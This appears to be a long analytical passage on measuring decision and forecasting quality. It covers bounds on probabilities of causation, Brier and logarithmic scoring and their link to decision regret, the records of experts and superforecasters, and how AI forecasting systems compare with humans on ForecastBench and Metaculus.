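|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without help | 50% | 10% |
| Succeeds only with help | 10% | 50% |
| Succeeds only without help | 0% | 40% |
| Fails with or without help | 40% | 0% |

Let b be the share of decisions that succeed only with help and c the share that succeed only without it. Subtracting one total from the other gives b − c = 10%. Since c cannot be negative, b is at least 10%. It also cannot exceed 50%, because a decision that needs help would fail without it, and only half of unassisted decisions fail. Successes with help make up 60% of assisted decisions, so

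0.10 / 0.60 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ 0.50 / 0.60.

The answer could therefore be anywhere between 17% and 83%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives these bounds and proves that narrowing them requires a different kind of data or further assumptions. A larger trial would not help, because both columns of the table produce the same results.

The average benefit may be enough to decide whether to adopt the system, but the two columns describe very different systems. In the left column, the advice rescues 10% of decisions and harms none. In the right column, it rescues 50% and ruins another 40%, so an organisation that could learn when to ignore it would gain a lot.

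If the advice never turns a success into a failure, c is zero and the probability of necessity is exactly 17%. This assumption is hard to defend for an adviser that can talk a leader out of a good choice. Without it, 17% is a minimum. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to a product more than doubles the risk of harm, since the product is then more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm. By the same rule, an AI system that succeeds 60% of the time would get credit for a particular success only if leaders succeeded less than 30% of the time on their own.

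Adding records of people who chose for themselves sometimes narrows the range greatly. In an example that Tian and Pearl admit is contrived, a trial finds that 1.6% of patients die with a drug and 1.4% without it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of those who refuse it. Deaths among those who refuse therefore amount to 1.4% of all patients, the same share the trial found would die without the drug. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have caused every death among its users. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug caused a user's death could have been as low as 12.5%. Knowing how the causes are connected can also narrow the bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains.

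For AI advice, the most useful extra record may be the choice the leader wrote down before seeing it. If the advice works only through the leader's choice, it cannot have been necessary when the choice stayed the same. If leaders change their minds in 20% of decisions, b + c is at most 20%. Since b − c is still 10%, b is at most 15%, and the upper bound falls from 83% to 25%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the rejected options would have turned out.

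## Forecasting scores and what they say about decisions

Anyone can check a forecast against what happened, without knowing what would have happened under a rejected option. This is the main reason forecasting has become the favourite proxy for judgment. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe competitions that show which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities. A typical question might be whether a government will fall by 1 June, which the organiser can answer by 2 June.

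Tournaments also produce results much faster than a career in government. The tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s had more than 400 questions over four years (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022, *False Dichotomy Alert*). At that rate, the 153 results it takes to recognise a skilled adviser would arrive in about 18 months instead of 51 years, or somewhat later if many of them share a cause. The organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because questions with obvious answers don't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

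### The Brier score

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average over all questions of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is t, the expected score is

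t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = t(1 − t) + (p − t)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals t. Scores that reward honesty in this way are called proper. The absolute difference between p and y isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect an average difference of 0.42 if they reported 70%, but only 0.30 if they reported 100%.

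The Brier score measures two abilities together. Suppose a forecaster answered 100 questions and 30 of the events happened. She gave a 10% chance on 60 questions, and 6 of those events happened. She gave an 80% chance on the other 40, and only 24 of those (60%) happened.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: the score for saying 30% every time | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.210 |
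| Minus discrimination: how far her two groups differ from 30% | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² | 0.060 |
| Plus calibration error: how far her stated probabilities are from the frequencies | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² | 0.016 |
| Brier score | | 0.166 |

A leader who knows her record can correct the calibration error by reading her 80% as 60%. This kind of adjustment can't fix poor discrimination, which is a weak ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. If 30% of possible threats occur, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which threats to prepare for.

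### From the score to decisions

Suppose a leader can pay a cost c to avoid a loss of 1. Evacuating an embassy might cost 10% as much as an attack on it, so c would be 0.1. The leader should act when p, the forecast probability of the loss, is higher than c. Regret is the leader's cost minus what someone who knew the future would have paid.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
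| Leader acts (c is below p) | 0 | c |
| Leader does nothing (c is above p) | 1 − c | 0 |

Now average the regret over every value of c from 0 to 1. If the event happens, only leaders with c above p have any regret, and if it doesn't, only those with c below p do:

event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2

event does not happen: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2

In both cases the average regret is half the Brier score. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out this link for weather forecasts in the 1960s. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give a general version, which they credit to the statistician Mark Schervish (1989). In this version, a proper score that gives perfect forecasts a zero is a weighted average of regret over the possible thresholds, and such scores differ only in their weights.

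Schervish's result is the formal case for using forecasts as a proxy for decision quality. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes it in terms of someone who will face a set of yes-or-no decisions but doesn't yet know which ones. If one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15 and another 0.20, people whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 1 will save an average of 2.5% of the amount at stake by following the first rather than the second.

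The derivation assumes that acting prevents the loss but does not change whether the event happens. This assumption holds for taking an umbrella but not for a blockade, which can start a war, so a leader choosing between a blockade and an air strike needs a separate forecast for each.

### A better score and a worse decision

A score averaged over all thresholds can mislead a leader who acts on only one. Suppose an attack has a true probability of 10% and protection costs 5% of the loss, so the leader should pay for it. One forecaster estimates the probability at 4% and another at 25%.

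| | Says 4% | Says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0936 | 0.1125 |
| What the leader does | Nothing | Pays for protection |
| Expected cost, as a share of the loss | 10% | 5% |

The leader loses twice as much by following the forecaster with the better score. A forecast of 4% misleads anyone whose threshold is between 4% and 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads anyone whose threshold is between 10% and 25%. The second range is wider, so the second forecaster gets a worse Brier score, but this leader's threshold is in the first range.

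*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging regret only over the plausible thresholds. If protection costs between 2% and 8% of the loss, the forecaster who says 25% gives the right advice throughout that range and gets the better score. Zhu and colleagues prefer to keep every threshold and give the relevant ones more weight. In their medical example, a 15% risk that a cancer will progress may justify surgery for a young patient with a threshold of 10%, but not for an older one with a threshold of 20%.

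An evaluator who knows the exact threshold for action could count only the mistakes the forecasts would have caused at that threshold. If it is 5%, one missed attack is as bad as 19 false alarms. But this score treats forecasts of 6% and 95% as the same because both lead to action. It therefore uses less of the information in each forecast, and the evaluator needs more questions to tell two forecasters apart.

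The choice of threshold matters less when one forecaster is better at every threshold. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate this with hypothetical figures based on earlier tournaments. An ordinary forecaster who catches half of the real threats raises a false alarm in 31% of harmless cases. A superforecaster, someone chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, catches as many with false alarms in only 16%. When each catches 84% of the threats, the false alarm rates are 67% and 50%. Any leader using these forecasts would do better with the superforecaster, however harmful a false alarm is.

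### Rare disasters

The Brier score gives little weight to errors about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster says 0.1%, and protection costs 0.5% of the potential loss. A leader who relies on the forecast will decline protection, which doubles the expected cost, but the error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.000081. Changing a forecast from 60% to 61%, when the true probability is 65%, improves the expected score by about 11 times as much. A forecaster who wants the best score therefore has almost no reason to spend time on the disaster.

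The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that it gives each threshold c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. Under this score, the error about the disaster matters about seven times as much as the ordinary adjustment. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) includes a case with real data in which the Brier and logarithmic scores rank two sets of forecasts in opposite orders.

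The logarithmic score doesn't fix the earlier example, because it also rewards a forecast of 4% more than one of 25%. No scoring rule can solve the problem that disasters happen too rarely to test forecasters. Over 100 questions with a 1% chance of disaster each, there is a 37% chance that none happens. If none does, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats one who correctly said 1%, under either score. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that methods for improving forecasts probably help less and less as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested where they stop helping.

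### What the score leaves out

Tournaments reward people for answering questions, but leaders also need someone to think of the right ones. The ExComm, for example, never followed up the question of whether the short-range rockets in Cuba had nuclear warheads. Some scoring systems also discourage people from answering hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to worsen her average by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. An organiser can prevent this by comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered.

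The forecasting company Good Judgment writes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that no benchmark tests the ability to choose questions. In its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that the benchmarks lack such a test.

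Forecasting scores also give no credit for inventing options. Scoring the ExComm's forecasts about air strikes and a blockade would not have rewarded a member for suggesting a private approach to Khrushchev. Nor can the scores settle disagreements about values. Two advisers may both think a blockade carries a 10% risk of war and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

An average score can hide whether a forecast came early enough for a leader to act on it. A confident warning ten days before the Falklands invasion would have come too late for a British submarine to arrive before the invasion. Many tournaments let people update their forecasts, and *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes a model that accounts for when they made each one. But the value of an early warning depends on how long the leader needs to respond.

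A good forecast doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent president would have done if CIA briefings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They suggest that he would have been more likely to act if he had seen figures on the briefers' past accuracy, so scores may make good advisers more persuasive. But the forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) thinks that a probability isn't enough by itself, and that decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. The Brier score doesn't measure how well a forecaster explains this.

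### Yes-or-no questions and real losses

A deeper objection is that yes-or-no predictions leave out how large an event will be, while the loss from a real exposure depends on its size. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) draw this distinction in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* and warn that using yes-or-no bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous. Morgan Stanley, for example, correctly predicted a crisis in subprime mortgages but lost billions of dollars because its hedge covered only a small fall.

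Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, developed the argument further in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). He describes a trader who says that the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the average change is then a fall of 2.3%.

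The problem is worst when the largest events are many times bigger than ordinary ones, as in wars. Suppose war deaths follow a power law, in which the chance of more than x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). The average toll of the wars that kill more than K people is then

K × α / (α − 1).

For wars that kill more than 100,000 people, this gives an average of 300,000 deaths if α is 1.5 and about 770,000 if α is 1.15. A forecaster could be exactly right about the chance of passing 100,000 and still leave the leader without knowing which average to plan for. An organiser can add questions about one million and ten million deaths, but the average still depends on the death tolls of wars above the highest threshold. Taleb notes that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets.

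In their later paper, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with near-term questions. They compare Taleb's criticism to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They agree that extreme risks need other methods, such as asking for probabilities across a whole range of outcomes. But they argue that nobody can prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and that choosing which ones to prepare for requires at least a rough idea of their probabilities. This last point seems right, and it means that better probabilities would be useful for extreme risks too, but it doesn't show that people who do well on ordinary questions can provide them.

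### Question clusters and early indicators

Because tournament questions are narrow, Good Judgment uses question clusters, which are sets of small questions that together help answer a large one. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* explains that a good cluster covers political, economic, financial, security and informational aspects of the issue. For example, an organiser who wants to know whether a rival country is preparing for war could ask whether it will call up reservists by March, move field hospitals to the border or stop exporting fuel.

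The small questions can also serve as early indicators when the large one won't resolve for years. Suppose a leader thinks that war has a 10% chance, and that a call-up of reservists has a 60% chance if war is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't. If the rival calls up its reservists, the probability of war should rise to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 31%.

A tournament can score people's forecasts of the call-up within weeks, but it doesn't score the 60% and 15% estimates that connect the call-up to war. Someone also has to judge how the indicators relate to each other. If all three appear and each is as informative as the call-up, the probability of war rises to 88% if they are independent, but only to 31% if the same military exercise would have produced all three. A forecaster could reach either conclusion and still have perfect Brier scores on the small questions.

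The evidence for this method therefore mostly shows that people can forecast the indicators. In a master class for Edge (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters saw about as accurately 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead. In earlier tournaments, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance at five years, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, acknowledges that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

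### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards effort on questions that nobody can resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate, and asking each forecaster to predict the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth should do the same, because an honest best estimate is then also the best guess at that group's median.

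The groups could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all find 100 million in a quick search, or all reach 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing the modelling too.

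In Karger and colleagues' first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that prizes would depend on their accuracy, on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. The table shows the groups' median errors on a scale where the chance group's average is zero and lower numbers are better.

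| How people could win | Error in the central estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| By accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| By matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

On the first measure, matching the superforecasters worked almost as well as rewarding accuracy, and on the second it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. The second measure is hard to interpret because it isn't proper. People gave five numbers for each quantity, from a very low estimate to a very high one, and the measure was the sum of the squared distances between those numbers and the result. They would have scored best by giving the same number five times, so the measure rewarded false certainty.

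A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters were competing to predict the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore considers the experiment closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy than to true reciprocal scoring. It also warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

The second study, in August 2020, used two groups that actually were predicting each other's forecasts. About a dozen forecasters in each group estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under current policies, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 13 alternatives. The two groups ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But both had read the same published models, so they may have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

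Karger and colleagues could check only the forecasts for current policies. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but there were 317,000 deaths in the first nine months. The forecasters' ranking of policies could still be right, but later research supports it only in part. That research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people had little effect, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

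Reciprocal scoring also penalises people for using information the others don't have. If everyone else puts the chance of war at 2%, a forecaster with good reasons to believe 10% will score better by saying 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group someone else will probably have the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For a group of 12, about the size they used, it is 28%. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small on average. A panel advising on secret plans would probably be small too, and a leader would most want to hear from the member who knows something the others have missed.

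## The forecasting records of experts and AI systems

A good forecasting score is much stronger evidence of skill if the same person gets another one the following year. Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a country's growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave every answer the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those with one big theory, and famous experts did somewhat worse than obscure ones.

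In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, in the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that about 2,800 volunteers took part in the first year. The team called the best 2%, about 60 people, superforecasters. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.125, compared with 0.185 for everyone else. This gap is weak evidence of skill, because the best 60 of 2,800 equally skilled people would also have better scores than the rest, by luck.

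The later years are much stronger evidence of skill. If only luck had separated the volunteers, about one of the 60 would have reached the top 2% again. In a typical year, about 70% of the superforecasters did, and individual scores correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next. With around 100 questions a year, luck alone can't explain that. But the organisers put superforecasters in teams together from the second year, so some of their lead came from working with other good forecasters.

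Intelligence analysts have a good record too. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was that their probabilities were too cautious, especially on the forecasts that mattered most for policy.

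These analysts' scores don't show that they were better than Tetlock's experts, because the two groups answered different questions. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would average a Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance and 0.24 on events with a 40% chance. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and nobody else forecast the same events.

### How ForecastBench works

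ForecastBench is a continuing forecasting contest for AI systems. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent leakage, where a system gets information about an outcome it isn't supposed to know, by asking only about things that haven't happened yet. Every two weeks, software generates a new set of questions, originally 1,000 and now 500, and teams have 24 hours to submit their forecasts.

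Half of the current questions are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates by filling in templates with public data. One asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each market question comes with the market's or website's probability for the event ten days before forecasts were due.

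In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. Nobody answered all 200, so the researchers scored each group's median forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Members of the public | 0.121 |
| Best language model, with market prices | 0.122 |
| Best language model, without market prices | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead over the best language model was highly significant (p < 0.001). Those models are now more than two years old.

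### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several language models.

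The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the institute called these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

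A p-value of 0.14 doesn't establish that they are equal. It corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, presumably in the superforecasters' favour. The 95% interval would include zero, but also a gap nearly three times as large as the one the institute observed. The evidence for parity is better for Cassi, whose gap was only about 0.2 standard errors.

The institute cautioned that it had not collected forecasts from superforecasters since 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It also said the results could change as more questions resolved. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December.

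Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human score is a snapshot from July 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute had conceded much of it, though Good Judgment would lose business if customers believed the claim. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services. It exaggerated somewhat in saying the superforecasters worked largely alone, since Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as events develop, and in this exercise they submitted one set and could not change it.

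Good Judgment also complained about the questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern novel events, and it stressed in its announcement that Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on them. But its examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A leader deciding whether to blockade an island needs answers to questions about which there is much less data.

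### Beating the price or copying it

An AI system can also do well on market questions by repeating the price. Good Judgment noted that forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations cited market prices as a main source. Superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions, according to Good Judgment. But the test covered little more than a dozen decisions, because it began in November 2024 and the central bank meets eight times a year.

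In the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench's market questions by submitting the market price unchanged. The table uses the contest's scale, on which a perfect score is 100 and always answering 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
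| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from their 2024 forecasts | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than guessing when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, their forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself. These models are simpler than the specialised systems at the top of the leaderboard, and nobody has published those systems' scores without a price. A government would most want those scores, because there is no market on the results of its own secret plans.

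Dominus then tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, using a standard correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The post describes this as a comparison with the price entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, which has fewer entries, 75% scored no better than someone who copied the earlier price.

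Only Cassi and the superforecasters clearly beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its rank on the same leaderboard. Even the superforecasters' result is based on 57 resolved questions from a single round.

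*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary language models. It estimates that the leading ones have added almost nothing to market prices since 2024, whereas superforecasters added at least some useful information in their one round.

Dominus also found that the published score for the same set of forecasts can change over time. In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score for the same forecasts had fallen to 75.6, because the contest adjusts its scale to the average difficulty of all its questions, and newer ones had been harder. The adjustment doesn't alter the ranking, but anyone who compared the April and August scores would think the superforecasters had got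 worse.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems with an old human score by having people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions in the spring 2026 season. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot onto the team.

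For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bot team averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season (p-value = 0.935).

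These results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because both sides answered the same questions at nearly the same time. They also weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. In July it said Metaculus's professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every competition, but they did not do so in the two latest seasons. Still, the 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either side could have been modestly better. The four best individual forecasters in the summer season were all human.

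People now use AI systems for research as well, so the professionals' recent scores may partly reflect AI help.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

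The Cup has only about 50 questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post written before the result, warns that luck plays a large part. If 100 serious entrants were equally skilled and 20 of them were AI systems, AI systems would take at least three of the top five places about 5% of the time. If 40 were AI systems, this would happen 31% of the time. The result is therefore surprising only if few of the serious entrants were AI systems.

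The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the AI companies that took part, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. People had taken the first two places in the spring Cup. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus, so there is no repeat result yet.

Some of the companies also bet on their forecasts. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which takes about 16 doublings. If a million people each staked everything on 16 even bets in a row, about 15 would win them all, so an extreme result found among a market's many users isn't proof of skill. FutureSearch, the company whose AI system came fifth in the Cup, had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. This return is smaller but easier to interpret, because the company set the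 sum aside to trade on its system's forecasts, though a few months of trading is still a short record.

### Years and decades ahead

All these AI results concern events that resolved within months. Even the best human forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. Tetlock reported that superforecasters can predict about five times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters with the same accuracy, but many strategic decisions depend on what happens years later.

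In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, some of them decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 shorter-term questions, which resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well, and substantially better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

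Three years is longer than most tournaments cover, so this is useful evidence that forecasting skill lasts beyond a few months. But the 38 questions were not independent, because someone who expected AI to progress slowly would have been wrong on all the AI questions. Forecasters may still be making this mistake, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both human and AI superforecasters underestimate AI progress. The usual method of starting from how often something happened in the past may work badly when a field changes this fast, and a good average over many subjects could hide that weakness.

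*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. The forecasts were about things that seldom change, such as which states have nuclear weapons and where borders lie. Specialists did better than generalists in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not in predicting border changes. So expertise can sometimes help over decades, though the specialists' advantage depends on a few cases, because very few states acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

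AI systems have no comparable record. ForecastBench includes some ten-year forecasts, but the first won't resolve until 2034.

### From better forecasts to better decisions

No published study seems to show that leaders make better decisions when their forecasters are more accurate, or that government offices with such forecasters decide better than those without. Governments are trying these forecasters anyway. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, and that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. A fund can use its profits to judge whether the forecasts helped, but a foreign ministry would need some other measure of whether it had decided well.

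In the Good Judgment Project's first year, superforecasters' Brier scores were 0.06 better than other people's. Under the assumptions that link Brier scores mathematically to decisions, the average saving from better forecasts, as a share of the amount at stake, is half the difference in scores. Leaders who acted on the superforecasters' forecasts rather than other people's would therefore have saved roughly 3% on average. If they had followed only one forecast in three, chosen at random, they would have saved about 1%.

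In *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) interviewed American officials about why crowd forecasting had not caught on in the intelligence agencies, despite evidence that it was accurate. They found that the three main barriers were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates, and poor knowledge of what the forecasting platforms could do.

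## Forecasting what each option would cause

Forecasters in a tournament predict what will happen, but a leader choosing between options needs to know what each would lead to. In October 1962 Kennedy needed one forecast for a blockade and another for an air strike, but once he had ordered the blockade, nobody could score the forecast for the strike. An adviser who put the risk of war at 10% for the blockade and 90% for the strike would have earned a Brier score of 0.01 when no war came. He would have earned the same score if he had put the risk for the strike at 5%, although that would have reversed his advice.

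Even a forecast that someone can score may not estimate what an option would cause. A conditional forecast is the probability of an event given that some condition is met. For war given that an army mobilises, statisticians write it as P(war | mobilise). A causal forecast is the probability of the event if somebody deliberately chooses an option, written P(war | do(mobilise)).

### A policy that arrives with the crisis

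Suppose a government has 1,000 disputes with a rival. In 200 of them the rival is secretly preparing to attack. The government often picks up signs of this and calls up its reservists, which makes war less likely.

| | War after mobilising | War without mobilising |
|---|---|---|
| Rival preparing to attack | 64 of 160 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Rival not preparing | 2 of 40 (5%) | 76 of 760 (10%) |
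| All disputes | 66 of 200 (33%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

Mobilising reduces the risk of war in both kinds of dispute. War is still more than twice as common when the government mobilises, because preparations for an attack are present in 80% of the cases with mobilisation but only 5% of those without. An accurate conditional forecast would put the chance of war at 33% with mobilisation and 12.5% without it, and a leader who took that difference as the effect of mobilising would wrongly decide against it.

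To correct for the hidden cause, an analyst gives each row the weight it has among all disputes, whatever the government did:

P(war | do(mobilise)) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

P(war | do(not mobilise)) = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

A leader who already knows that the rival is preparing to attack should use the top row instead, and compare 40% with 60%.

The usual way of scoring forecasts makes the confusion worse. Organisers cancel a conditional question if the condition isn't met, so they would score a forecast about mobilisation only in the 200 disputes where mobilisation happened. A forecaster who gave the correct causal answer of 12% would expect a Brier score 0.044 worse than one who said 33%.

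In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the company FutureSearch describes asking the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage would be with and without an American law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model's estimates were 62% with the law and 8% without it. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its explanation was that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would itself make a disaster more likely. The higher estimate therefore did not reflect an expectation that the pause would cause disasters.

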